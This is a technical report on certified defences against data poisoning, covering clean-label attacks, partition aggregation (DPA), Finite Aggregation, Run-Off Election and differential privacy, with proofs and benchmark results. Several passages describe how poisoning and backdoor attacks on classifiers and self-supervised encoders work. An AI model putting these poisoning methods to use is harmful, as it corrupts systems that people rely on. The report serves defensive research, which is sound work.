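# Certified robustness to inserted training points: partition aggregation, bagging and differential privacy

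## What a guarantee against inserted training points says

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds, alters or removes training examples so that the trained machine-learning model makes mistakes of the attacker's choosing. Many models train on material that outsiders supply, such as product reviews or web pages, so adding examples can be as easy as opening an account. A certified defence is a training method with a proof that a given prediction will stay the same as long as the attacker adds no more than a certain number of examples, whatever those examples contain. Researchers have mostly built such proofs either by training many models on separate parts of the data and letting them vote, or by training with differential privacy, a technique originally developed to protect personal records.

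### An attack that uses only true examples

Suppose a factory measures its parts on a scale from 0 to 10, and every part at 5 or above is faulty. A learning algorithm has to find that cut-off from three examples: sound parts at 1 and 2, and a faulty part at 9. It puts the cut-off at 5.5, halfway between the highest sound part and the lowest faulty one. (A support vector machine, a standard classifier that keeps its boundary as far as possible from both classes, does this when there is only one measurement.) The classifier correctly classifies a new part at 6 as faulty. An attacker then adds one training example, a real part at 4.9, correctly labelled as sound. The cut-off moves to (4.9 + 9)/2 = 6.95, and the classifier now classifies the part at 6 as sound.

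The added example is a truthful insertion, a training example with correct content and a correct label that someone chose because it misleads the learner. Re-measuring every part in the training set would reveal no errors, and a rule that deletes false records would delete nothing. The harm comes entirely from which example was chosen. An honest sample of parts near the boundary would have included some faulty ones at 5.2 or 5.6, and the cut-off would have been close to 5.

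Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021) proved in *Robust learning under clean-label attack* that support vector machines on high-dimensional data have the same weakness. In their construction, the positive examples lie on half a sphere. The attacker adds one correctly labelled negative example just across the boundary, closer to the test input than any positive training example, and the prediction for the test input flips. To keep such one-point attacks rare, the learner needs a number of training examples that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

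An attack may not show up in overall accuracy either. Blum and colleagues describe a learner for numbers between 0 and 1 that labels as positive the widest stretch containing no negative training example. Suppose that every number is actually negative, and that the training set has negatives at 0.10, 0.45, 0.65 and 0.95. The widest empty stretch runs from 0.10 to 0.45, so the learner correctly labels the attacker's target, 0.5, as negative. The attacker then adds two true negatives, at 0.28 and 0.80. The widest stretch now runs from 0.45 to 0.65, so the learner wrongly labels 0.5 as positive. Yet if test inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the error rate falls from 35% to 20%.

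Neural networks are vulnerable to a close relative of this attack. Shafahi and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, let a trusted authority label all the injected images and still got a chosen test image misclassified. With 50 injected images, they succeeded in up to 60% of attempts when all the network's layers were retrained. An optimisation procedure had crafted the images, so only their labels were true. Attacks in this family are usually called "clean-label" attacks. Screening for odd-looking examples, which is separate from checking labels, is also difficult. Heinzler (2025), in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, points out that a system that takes in examples one at a time cannot feasibly run an outlier test on each one.

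### The attacker, the certificate and the score

Certified defences assume an attacker who knows the whole training set, the learning algorithm and the test input, and who may add up to r examples with any content and any labels, where r is the insertion budget. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, justify assuming full knowledge by arguing that security should not rest on secrecy and that a determined attacker can often reverse-engineer the details. They focus on added examples because systems collect new reviews and feedback all the time, whereas an attacker would have to break in to change stored data. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, likewise treat insertion as the most practical threat.

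The one exception to the attacker's full knowledge is the random noise that some defences add during training. The attacker knows the distribution of this noise but not the values the defender draws. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) describe this attacker in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*.

Write A(D, x) for the label that a learning algorithm A gives to the test input x after training on the dataset D. A certificate for x against r insertions is a proof that

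A(D ∪ I, x) = A(D, x) for every collection I of at most r examples.

The certified radius of x is the largest r for which the defender has such a proof. For the factory part at 6 it is 0, since one insertion can flip the prediction. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe the certificate as a lower bound on the size of any successful attack. The prediction may tolerate more insertions than the radius, because an attack that the proof doesn't rule out may not exist.

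The formula requires only that the prediction stay the same, not that it be correct. A useless classifier that ignores its training data and calls every part sound has an unlimited radius on every input. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at r, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certified radius of at least r. Suppose the defended model gets four of five test inputs right, with radii 12, 7, 3 and 0, and gets the fifth wrong with radius 20. Its clean accuracy, the accuracy when nobody has poisoned the training data, is 80%. Its certified accuracy at r = 5 is 40%. Clean accuracy here always refers to the defended model, and it is often lower than an ordinary model would reach on the same data.

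*Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) reports a certified accuracy of 91.1% at 100 poisoned examples on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. This means that at least 91.1% of the test images are classified correctly whichever 100 examples the attacker picks, up to a small statistical error in how the method estimates its votes. The guarantee holds even if the attacker picks a different 100 for each test image. A real attacker must use one poisoned training set for all of them, so accuracy under a real attack of that size could well be higher.

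Most certificates also cover deletions and replacements, and for that they need a common measure of how far apart two training sets are. Levine and Feizi use the symmetric difference, the number of examples that are in one of the two sets but not in both:

|D ⊖ D′| = |D \ D′| + |D′ \ D|.

An insertion or a deletion adds one to this count. A replacement adds two, because the old example is missing from D′ and the new one is missing from D. Relabeling an example also adds two, since an image labeled "cat" and the same image labeled "dog" are different training examples. A radius of nine in this measure therefore covers nine insertions, or four replacements plus one insertion or deletion.

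Jia and colleagues instead take the size of the larger dataset minus the number of examples that the two share, so a replacement counts as one change. Both conventions also appear in the literature on differential privacy, where *A glossary of differential privacy terms* lists "add-or-remove" and "replace-one" definitions of neighbouring databases. The two counts agree for pure insertions, so those budgets are comparable across papers, but comparing budgets for replacements requires checking which convention each paper uses.

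### Guarantees of other kinds

A certificate for one test input is different from a guarantee about average accuracy, though the two are easy to confuse. Steinhardt and colleagues give guarantees of the average kind for a defender who removes outliers and then trains on the remaining data. They bound the worst average loss that any attacker can cause. In the idealised case where the outlier filter uses the true centre of each class, their bounds keep test error below 7% for telling handwritten ones from sevens and below 10% for telling dogs from fish, even after the attacker adds 30% poisoned data. The bounds depend on the assumptions that performance on the clean training data is close to performance on test data, and that the filter removes little that matters from the clean data. On a set of film reviews, however, an attack got past the filter and raised the error from 12% to 23% with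 only 3% poisoned data.

Even a good average bound leaves the attacker free to choose where the remaining errors fall. In the example of the widest empty stretch, a guarantee that the error rate stays below 35% would have held throughout the attack, even though the prediction at 0.5 flipped. Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026), in *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions*, proved for a broad range of two-class problems that any rule which fits its training data perfectly keeps its standard bound on average error, however many correctly labelled examples an adversary adds. Some learners that are optimal on clean data do get worse. Even where the bound holds, it does not rule out an error on the particular loan application or medical scan that an attacker targets.

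Guarantees against label flips assume a different attacker, who can change only the labels of a limited number of training examples. The defender can therefore trust the inputs. Levine and Feizi use this in a variant of their voting method, in which every model trains on all the images without labels but receives only its own portion of the labels. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they certify at least half of the test images against more than 300 label flips, but against only nine insertions or deletions when the attacker can alter the images as well.

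The figure of 300 does not apply to a truthful attacker. A truthful insertion flips no labels, so it counts as an attack of size zero under the label-flip guarantee, but it changes the inputs that the proof holds fixed. In the variant just described, a single added image would reach every voting model, because all of them train on the full set of images. A defender who worries about true but carefully chosen examples needs a certificate that covers insertions.

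Such a certificate covers every possible insertion, true or false, so it also holds against an attacker who can add only true examples. The defender does not need to know which examples are true, or even what truth would mean for a badly defined label. However, because the proof also has to cover false examples, the certified radius may understate how safe a prediction is against that attacker.

A prediction can have a certified radius of 0 against arbitrary insertions even when no number of truthful (correctly labeled) insertions can change it. Consider a learner that labels as positive the shortest interval containing all the positive training examples. Suppose the correct label is positive from 0.35 to 0.65 and negative elsewhere, and the training set has positives at 0.40 and 0.60 and a negative at 0.10. The learner correctly labels the test input 0.8 as negative. Truthful insertions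 can't change that, because they can't add a positive above 0.65. But one point at 0.9 falsely labeled positive extends the interval past 0.8 and flips the prediction.

Johny (2026), in *When Does More Correct Data Hurt?*, calls a learner "insertion-stable" if adding correctly labelled examples can never enlarge the region where it errs, and proves that a general rule of this shortest-interval kind has the property. The factory's cut-off rule does not, since one true example widened its region of error from 5–5.5 to 5–6.95. How much a general certificate understates the defender's robustness therefore depends on the learner, and for some learners a single true example does as much damage as the certificate allows for.

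### Differential privacy

In the examples so far the same training data always produce the same model. Differential privacy is a property of training procedures that use randomness, where the same data can lead to many different models, each with some probability. In plain words, adding or removing one record may change the probability of any outcome only slightly. Formally, a randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ by one added or removed record, and for every set E of possible outcomes,

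Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ.

Either dataset can be D, so the inequality limits how far a probability can fall as well as how far it can rise. For poisoning, a useful choice of E is the set of all models that misclassify a particular test input. Suppose training on clean data produces such a model in 10% of runs. With ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.105, so after the attacker inserts one example the probability is at most about 11.05%, plus δ. With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.72 and the limit is about 27.2%, plus δ. At ε = 0 and δ = 0, the data would have no influence on the model, so it could not learn anything from them.

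δ is a small allowance for outcomes that break the e^ε limit. It has to be far smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of records, because a procedure that published one randomly chosen record in full would satisfy the definition with δ at about 1/n, even though it isn't private.

Privacy and robustness to poisoning both require a model that hardly depends on any single record. If one person's record barely alters the model, little can be learned about that person from the model, and a planted record has equally little effect. The inequality holds for every pair of neighbouring datasets, so it applies whether or not the planted record is true. Ma and colleagues prove that the protection weakens as the attacker poisons more examples. The privacy guarantee bounds the probability of a wrong prediction, whereas the certificate above fixes the prediction itself. Turning this bound into such a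 certificate takes a further step, such as defining the model's prediction as the label that is most probable over the randomness of training.

Levine and Feizi use k for the number of parts into which they divide the training set, Jia and colleagues use it for the number of examples in a random subsample, and Ma and colleagues use it for the number of poisoned examples. This report uses a different letter for each quantity. The insertion budget is r. The number of shards is S, where each shard is a part of the training set used to train one model. The size of a random subsample is b, the size of the whole training set before any insertion is n, and the parameters of differential privacy are ε and δ.

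## Splitting the training set by hash and taking a vote

One true example was enough to flip the single model's classification of the factory part at 6. Suppose the factory now measures several hundred parts, divides the records into five sets and computes a separate cut-off from each. The cut-offs are 4.8, 5.2, 5.5, 5.9 and 6.3, so four of the five models classify the part at 6 as faulty and one classifies it as sound. The attacker's sound part at 4.9 can go into only one set and so can move only one cut-off. At worst the vote changes from 4–1 to 3–2 and the part at 6 is still classified as faulty, so its certified radius has risen from 0 to 1.

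Levine and Feizi built Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) on this idea. It replaces the five cut-offs with neural networks, and the original experiments used between 50 and 3,000 of them.

### From hash to vote

The defender chooses the number of shards, S, and a hash function h, which is a fixed rule that turns any training example into a whole number. Training and prediction then take three steps:

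1. Put each training example t into shard number h(t) mod S, the remainder after dividing h(t) by S.
2. Train one base model on each shard, using only the examples in that shard and a procedure that always gives the same model for the same examples.
3. For a test input x, let every base model vote for a class, and write v_c(x) for the number of votes that class c receives. Predict the class with the most votes. If two classes tie, predict the one with the lower class number.

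For images, Levine and Feizi used the sum of all pixel values as the hash. If the pixels add up to 25,307 and S is 1,200, the remainder is 107 and the image goes into shard 107. These sums are much larger than S, so the remainders spread fairly evenly and the shards are similar in size. Other hashes work too. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses MD5, a standard function that computes short fingerprints of files.

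### The theorem and its proof

Let c be the class that DPA predicts for x after training on the dataset D. Levine and Feizi's theorem gives x the certified radius

R(x) = ⌊ ( v_c(x) − max over c′ ≠ c of [ v_c′(x) + 1(c′ < c) ] ) / 2 ⌋.

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. The term 1(c′ < c) equals 1 if the rival class c′ has a lower number than c, and 0 otherwise. It is needed because a rival with a lower number wins a tie, so c must stay at least one vote ahead of it. By the theorem, DPA still predicts c after training on any dataset D′ with |D ⊖ D′| ≤ R(x). Each insertion adds one to this difference, so the prediction holds for every insertion budget r up to R(x).

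The proof uses the fact that an example's hash depends only on its own content, so each example that is in only one of the two datasets belongs to exactly one shard. A shard can differ between D and D′ only if one of these examples hashes into it, so at most |D ⊖ D′| shards differ. Because training is deterministic, every unchanged shard produces the same base model and the same vote, and at most R(x) votes change.

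Each changed vote narrows the lead of c over a rival c′ by at most two, which happens when the vote moves from c to c′, so that c loses one vote and c′ gains one. After R(x) changed votes, the lead is therefore at least v_c(x) − v_c′(x) − 2R(x), which is at least 1(c′ < c) by the definition of R(x). So c is still ahead of every class that would win a tie against it and at least level with all the others, and DPA predicts c.

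Suppose 1,200 base models vote on an image of a handwritten digit. The digit 3 gets 700 votes, 8 gets 300, and other digits share the remaining 200. The lead is 400, and 3 wins ties against 8, so the certified radius is 200. If an attacker inserts 200 examples and each flips a different model from 3 to 8, the vote is 500 to 500 and the prediction is still 3. One more flipped model makes it 499 to 501, and the prediction becomes 8. If 8 had started with 700 votes and 3 with 300, the radius would be (700 − 301)/2 rounded down, which is 199, because 3 would win a tie.

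An attack with 201 insertions works only if every inserted example flips the vote of the model trained on its shard. The theorem assumes that any shard receiving a new example switches its vote to the strongest rival class.

The formula also limits the radius to S/2, because the winning class can have at most S votes and its rival at least 0. With 1,200 shards the maximum is 600, and only inputs on which all the models agree reach it. To certify r insertions, the defender therefore needs at least 2r shards, which leaves each base model at most n/(2r) training examples on average. If r is 1% of the training set, each model gets at most 50 examples on average, regardless of the training set's size.

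### What the training code has to guarantee

The proof works for any base model, as long as each vote depends on one shard and nothing else. Ordinary training code breaks this condition in several ways.

The guarantee can fail if the shards are chosen badly. Suppose a defender sorts the training examples and assigns them to shards in rotation, the first to shard 1, the second to shard 2 and so on. The shards are then almost exactly equal in size, which is good for accuracy. But if an attacker inserts one example that sorts to the front, every other example moves to the next shard, so all S models can change. Choosing each example's shard by a hash of its own content avoids this, because no other example can affect the hash. Gosch and colleagues state the condition more generally, that an object's shard may depend on other data only if an attacker cannot alter that data.

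The order of examples within a shard also matters. Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model after each small batch, so training on the same examples in a different order gives a different model. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) changed only the order in which a network received its training data. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy fell from 90.5% to about 79% when they reordered whole batches, and to about 31% or less when they reordered individual images.

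Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples in each shard by pixel values and label before training. They also fix the random seed, which determines choices such as how the code crops each image. The certificate then holds unchanged if an attacker shuffles the stored dataset, because sorting undoes the shuffle. It does not cover the kind of attack Shumailov and colleagues describe, in which code inside the training system picks the batches after any sorting.

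Levine and Feizi use each shard's number as its seed rather than the same seed for every shard. On MNIST with 1,200 shards, this raised clean accuracy from 95.33% to 95.85%. They suggest that with a shared seed, images are cropped in the same pattern for every model, so the models tend to make the same mistakes, which a vote cannot correct.

The easiest mistake to overlook is sharing a statistic across shards. Image classifiers commonly rescale their inputs using the average and spread of the pixel values in the training data. Levine and Feizi took their network and training settings from code that Gidaris and colleagues had published in 2018. That code computed these constants from the whole training set even when it trained a network on a small part of it. Levine and Feizi describe this as a minor error and compute the constants separately for each shard. In DPA the error would void the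 certificate, because one inserted image would slightly shift the average for all S models, and every model that was nearly undecided about x could change its vote.

The same problem arises if a defender removes outliers from the whole dataset before hashing it, since an inserted example can change which records the filter deletes from other shards. Tuning the learning rate on the whole dataset has a similar effect. The defender can safely do both within each shard.

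### Copies and chosen shards

Exact copies of an example have the same hash, so they fall into one shard. An attacker who uploads the same image a thousand times can therefore change only one vote. Wang and colleagues write the theorem for training sets with repeated examples, where each copy adds one to the size of the attack, so the formula counts this attack as a thousand insertions. Near copies can fall into different shards. With the pixel-sum hash, making one pixel one level brighter moves an image into the next shard, and nobody would notice the change.

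An attacker can therefore choose the shard of every inserted example, even a truthful one, since slightly brightening one pixel can change a photograph's shard while leaving it a correct photograph of its subject. The theorem already allows for this. Its proof assumes that each insertion reaches a different shard and moves a vote from the winner to its closest rival, and choosing the shards cannot achieve more than that, so the defender doesn't need to keep the hash secret. An attacker with no control over the shards does slightly worse, because 200 examples that fall at random into 1,200 shards reach about 184 different ones on average.

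The pixel sum also does not depend on the label, so an image stays in its shard when someone relabels it. Relabelling an image adds two to the symmetric difference but can change only one vote. With this hash, a prediction with a radius of 200 stays the same when up to 200 images are relabelled, although the general theorem guarantees this for only 100.

### The original results

Levine and Feizi tested DPA on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a collection of 39,209 training photographs in 43 classes. Their certificates were the first of this kind against arbitrary insertions and deletions. Later methods have improved on them by letting shards overlap or by refining the vote. The median radius in the table is the largest attack size for which half of the test images are both correctly classified and certified.

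| Dataset | S | Examples per shard | Accuracy of base models | Clean accuracy of the vote | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
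| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

A radius of 448 is about 0.75% of the training set on MNIST, and a radius of 9 is about 0.02% on CIFAR-10. With 1,000 shards, CIFAR-10 has no median radius because fewer than half of the test images are classified correctly even without an attack.

More shards raised the median radius on MNIST and lowered it on the other two datasets. The radius is half the lead in votes, and the lead is the number of shards, S, times the gap between the vote shares of the top two classes. With a larger S, each percentage point of that gap protects against more insertions. But each base model also gets fewer examples, so the models become less accurate and agree less often, and the gap shrinks. On MNIST, the median radii correspond to a gap of about 75% of the votes with 1,200 shards and 34% with 3,000. The gap shrank by a factor of 2.2 while S grew by a factor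 of 2.5, so the radius rose a little. On CIFAR-10, the gap shrank from about 36% to 4%, a factor of nine, while S grew by a factor of five, so the radius fell.

An experiment on traffic signs separates the two effects. The photographs vary widely in brightness, and a small shard may contain some signs only in daylight or only in shadow. Levine and Feizi evened out the contrast of each image and kept S at 50. Base-model accuracy rose from 73.94% to 80.98%, and the median radius rose from 20 to 23. The correction to each image depends only on that image, so it doesn't affect the proof.

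The vote makes up for weak base models better when they make different mistakes. On MNIST with 3,000 shards, the average model is right about half the time, yet the vote is right on 93% of the images because the wrong votes scatter over nine other digits. On CIFAR-10 with 50 shards, the average model is right 56% of the time but the vote reaches only 70%, so many of the models must be confusing the same images in the same way.

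On CIFAR-10, the best number of shards S depends on the attack size the defender expects, which the median does not show. Wang and colleagues reran DPA and reported certified accuracy at several attack sizes. At r = 10, it was slightly higher with 50 shards than with 250 (46.44% against 44.31%), but at r = 20 it was far lower (19.36% against 34.01%). With 250 shards, 13.55% of the test images were still certified at r = 50, which is twice the largest r that 50 shards can certify. Splitting further therefore lowers accuracy on hard images but gives easy ones a much larger radius.

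These methods are hard to use on small datasets. Gosch and colleagues tested plain partitioning on Cora-ML, a network of research papers in seven subject classes, against an attacker who can change labels. With 281 shards, each base model had four labelled papers on average, fewer than the number of classes. Even with 80 shards, accuracy was about 40%, compared with 78.77% for a single model trained on the undivided data.

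### The semi-supervised variant and inserted inputs

Levine and Feizi's semi-supervised DPA (SS-DPA) is a variant for attackers who can change only labels. On CIFAR-10, it first trains a feature extractor on all 50,000 images without labels, using SimCLR, a method that learns to produce similar features for differently distorted versions of the same image. It then fits a separate linear classifier to the features and labels in each shard. The vote and the formula for the radius are the same as before.

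With 1,000 shards on CIFAR-10, the base models' accuracy is 75.83%, compared with 23.20% for DPA. The vote has a clean accuracy of 89.02% and a median radius of 392 label flips. With 50 shards, the models agree so often that the median radius is the maximum possible. Levine and Feizi report it as 25, although the tie-breaking term limits the radius to 24 for every class except the lowest-numbered one. They probably list the first attack size at which certified accuracy drops below one half, in which case their other medians may also be one too high.

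Even 392 understates how robust such a system can be, because the formula assumes that a single flipped label is enough to switch a base model. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates, for every base model and every class, the smallest number of flipped labels that would switch the model to that class. It then finds the combination of switches that changes the winner with the fewest flips in total. With 10 shards on CIFAR-10, this method certified half of the correctly classified images against 219 label flips, compared with the five that the ceiling of S/2 would have allowed.

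In the same experiment, 1,000 shards gave only 173. As the shards became smaller, the calculated radius converged to the one from Levine and Feizi's formula, because one flipped label could switch a model trained on so few. The S/2 ceiling therefore limits methods that count votes without analysing the models, and a defender who can analyse them may do better with fewer shards. However, the calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks and covers only label flips. A version for insertions would have to consider all possible new examples and find the smallest number that could switch each model, which was one for the factory's cut-off rule.

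SS-DPA gives no protection against inserted inputs, partly because it sorts the images and assigns them to shards by position. One new image can therefore move all the later ones into different shards. Going back to hashing easily fixes the sharding problem. When Levine and Feizi did so, the median certified robustness on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 shards fell only from 392 to 387.

The real obstacle is the shared feature extractor, through which one inserted image can still reach every model. Hashing does nothing about that.

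An extreme case shows how much the method benefits from trusting the input images. To distinguish handwritten ones from sevens, Levine and Feizi gave each base model a single label. The models all share one division of the unlabelled images into two clusters, so the labels are needed only to decide which cluster is which digit. The result is 95.5% accuracy, certified against 5,952 flipped labels out of 13,007. However, the whole system depends on two cluster centres, and every training image, including any that an attacker adds, affects where those centres lie.

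Attackers can exploit shared learning from unlabelled data in practice. *PoisonedEncoder* (2022) describes an attack that adds crafted images to the unlabelled data used to train a SimCLR-type feature extractor. Classifiers built on that extractor then assign test images chosen by the attacker to classes the attacker also chose, while remaining accurate on other images. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) describes an attack in which the added images make up at most about 0.5% of the unlabelled data, but the attacker must also modify the test image.

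Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, needed even less poisoned data against a different family of methods, in which a model guesses labels for the unlabelled images and then trains on its guesses. He inserted a series of blends that lead step by step from a correctly labelled image to the target. The model gives the first blend that image's label, then gives the second blend the same label, and so on until it mislabels the target. Inserting 0.1% of the dataset size was enough, which would be about 50 images on CIFAR-10.

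A defender can keep most of the benefit by training the feature extractor on images the attacker cannot reach, then freezing it. If the defender hashes the remaining labelled examples into shards, each inserted example again affects one classifier and one vote, and DPA's theorem applies unchanged.

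## Overlapping shards, second-round votes and guarantees over many test inputs

Under DPA, an attacker needs about one insertion for every two votes of lead. A defender who wants a larger guarantee can add shards, but each model then gets less data. Three later methods keep the amount of data per model the same. Finite Aggregation changes which models an insertion can affect, Run-Off Election changes how the votes determine a prediction, and collective certificates bound how many predictions a single poisoned training set can change across the whole test set.

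### Finite Aggregation

An attacker facing DPA can choose which shards to poison, and the best choices are shards whose models vote for the winning class. Wang and colleagues make such choices harder to find by tying models together. Their method, Finite Aggregation, keeps DPA's S and adds a second number, d:

1. Hash every training example into one of S × d small pieces.
2. Give each piece to d of the S × d base models by a fixed rule, so that every model trains on d pieces. That is about n/S examples, the same as in DPA.
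3. Take the plurality vote of all S × d models.

Wang and colleagues implement the rule in step 2 by drawing d different offsets once, from a random generator with a fixed seed. Piece j goes to the models numbered j plus each offset, wrapping back to the first model after the last. With d = 1 the method is DPA.

An inserted example falls into one piece and so reaches exactly d models. In the worst case all d of them switch to a rival class c′. A model that had voted for the winner c then cuts the lead by two and a model that had voted for some third class cuts it by one. A model that was voting for c′ anyway changes nothing. The total damage from one insertion into piece j is

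w_j(c′) = sum over the d models trained on piece j of [ 1 + 1(model votes c) − 1(model votes c′) ],

and the prediction for x holds against r insertions if, for every rival c′,

sum of the r largest w_j(c′) ≤ v_c(x) − v_c′(x) − 1(c′ < c).

If two poisoned pieces share a model, the sum counts that model twice. This overstates the damage, so the certificate is still valid.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the gain with a picture of a cat. Under DPA, six models give three votes to cat and one each to dog, deer and bird. One insertion can change a cat vote to dog, which ties the two classes at two votes each, so the certified radius is 0 if dog wins ties. Under Finite Aggregation with d = 2, twelve models give six votes to cat and two each to dog, deer and bird. Suppose the two models sharing a piece never both vote for cat. One insertion can then remove only one cat vote while adding two dog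 votes, so cat still wins 5 to 4 and the radius is 1.

If some pair of models had both voted for cat, w_j would have been 4 and the radius 0 again. The method helps only when models that share data disagree, which they seldom do on easy images. For example, if 90% of the models vote for the winner on an image, with S = 50 and d = 32, and the votes are independent, about 3% of the 1,600 pieces (some 55) would reach only models that vote for the winner. That is more than enough for an attacker with 20 insertions, so each insertion does as much damage as in DPA.

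Whatever the value of d, the radius is also at most S·g/(1 + g), where g is the lead as a share of all votes. This is because w_j averages d(1 + g) over all the pieces, and the r largest values average at least that much. The corresponding figure for DPA is S·g/2. For a lead of 36% with S = 50, the limit is 13, compared with 9 for DPA. For a unanimous vote both formulas give S/2, so the largest possible radius is the same as DPA's.

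The measured gains are consistent with this. On CIFAR-10 with S = 50 and d = 32, certified accuracy rose from 46.44% to 50.31% at r = 10, but only from 19.36% to 19.93% at r = 20. The largest gains were 3.05 percentage points on MNIST and 4.77 on traffic signs. Clean accuracy hardly changed, because each model had as much data as before.

The defender must train d times as many models as with DPA, and each takes as much computation as one of DPA's. With d = 32, that means 1,600 networks instead of 50 for CIFAR-10, and 38,400 instead of 1,200 for MNIST. Smaller values of d help little. On CIFAR-10, five times the training added 0.18 points at r = 10.

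### Run-Off Election

A neural network scores every class, but in DPA each model votes only for its highest-scoring class. If that class is not one of the two leading classes, the vote doesn't help decide between them. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a second round. The first round is the same as in DPA, and the two classes with the most votes go through. Every model then votes for whichever of the two it scores higher.

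Suppose seven models give three votes to cat, two to dog, one to deer and one to bird, and ties go to the class that comes first in the alphabet. DPA's radius is 0 because one inserted training point could move a vote from cat to dog, and dog would then win 3 to 2. In a run-off between cat and dog, if the deer and bird models both score cat above dog, cat wins 5 to 2, and still wins 4 to 3 after the same insertion. If the other five models also prefer cat to deer and to bird, no single insertion can change the result, and the radius is 1.

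A large lead in the second round can be misleading, though. Take 100 models that give 35 votes to cat, 33 to dog and 32 to deer, where every deer model prefers cat to dog. Cat wins the run-off by 67 to 33, and the attacker would have to turn 18 models to reverse that. There are two cheaper attacks:

- *Removing cat in the first round.* Three insertions that take votes from cat, giving one to dog and two to deer, make the count 32, 34 and 34. Cat does not reach the second round.
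- *Changing cat's opponent.* One insertion that moves a vote from dog to deer sends deer through instead of dog. If the remaining dog models prefer deer to cat, deer wins the run-off by 65 to 35.

The certificate has to cover all of these. Write need(c, c′) for the number of insertions that class c′ requires to overtake class c. It is half the lead, rounded up, where the lead includes one extra vote if c wins ties, and it is 0 if c′ is already ahead. For the predicted class c and the runner-up s, Rezaei and colleagues compute

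R₁ = the fewest insertions that put two rivals ahead of c in the first round,

R₂ = min over rivals c′ of max{ need(s, c′) in the first round, need(c, c′) in a direct vote between c and c′ }.

R₂ contains a maximum because a new opponent has to both reach the second round and win it. The first term is 0 for the runner-up. The attacker needs at least min(R₁, R₂) insertions, so the certified radius is min(R₁, R₂) − 1.

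R₁ takes a little more work, since the attacker has to divide the stolen votes between two rivals. Let g₁ and g₂ be the leads over them, again counting ties. Moving one vote from c to the first rival cuts g₁ by two and g₂ by one, and moving it to the second does the reverse. While both leads are at least 2, the fewest insertions T therefore follow the rule

T(g₁, g₂) = 1 + min{ T(g₁ − 2, g₂ − 1), T(g₁ − 1, g₂ − 2) }.

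When either lead is 1 or less, T is half the larger lead, rounded up. In the 100-model example, the leads are 3 and 4, and T(3, 4) = 3.

If the models that voted for dog in that example score cat above deer, the radius is 2, against 1 for DPA. If they score deer higher, the radius is 0, so the second round makes the prediction less robust. Such cases seem to be uncommon in the tests. With the same 250 models on CIFAR-10, the second round raised certified accuracy at r = 40 from 18.99% to 23.16%. On MNIST with 1,200 models, it raised certified accuracy at r = 500 from 32.42% to 37.15%. At small attack sizes the second round sometimes lowers certified accuracy slightly, for example by 0.07 percentage points on traffic signs at r = 5 with 100 shards, because the prediction now also depends on models that have learned little that is relevant to the image.

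Run-Off Election needs no extra training. With S = 250 on CIFAR-10, Rezaei and colleagues trained all the models in about 3 hours on one graphics card, while Finite Aggregation with d = 16 took 47.3 hours. Run-Off Election was slightly behind at r = 10 (46.14% against 46.52%) and ahead from r = 20 onwards.

### The best figures on CIFAR-10

The two methods can be combined by holding a run-off after a Finite Aggregation vote. At an anonymous reviewer's suggestion, Rezaei and colleagues also tested "boosted DPA", another way to use extra computation. The defender trains d models on each shard with different random seeds, averages their scores and counts the result as one vote. An insertion still reaches only one shard, so DPA's theorem applies unchanged. The table gives certified accuracy with S = 50.

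| Method | Models trained | r = 5 | r = 10 | r = 15 | r = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 50 | 58.07% | 46.44% | 33.46% | 19.36% |
| DPA with run-off | 50 | 59.80% | 49.09% | 36.04% | 21.30% |
| Finite Aggregation, d = 32 | 1,600 | 61.31% | 50.31% | 36.03% | 19.93% |
| Finite Aggregation with run-off, d = 32 | 1,600 | 62.56% | 52.55% | 38.83% | 21.97% |
| Boosted DPA with run-off, d = 16 | 800 | 61.87% | 52.71% | 41.51% | 27.47% |
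| Boosted DPA with run-off, d = 32 | 1,600 | 65.99% | 61.51% | 56.13% | 47.61% |

The last row is the highest, but I would not rely on it, because the jump from the row above seems doubtful. Doubling the reruns per shard raised certified accuracy at r = 20 by 20 points. The same doubling on traffic signs added 0.4 points at r = 20, and going from 8 to 16 reruns on CIFAR-10 with S = 250 added 0.2.

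 The row for d = 16 is therefore the safer guide.

The defender needs more shards for larger budgets. With S = 250 and d = 16, Finite Aggregation with a run-off certified 40.71% of the test images at r = 20 and 20.52% at r = 50. Fifty insertions equal 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training set.

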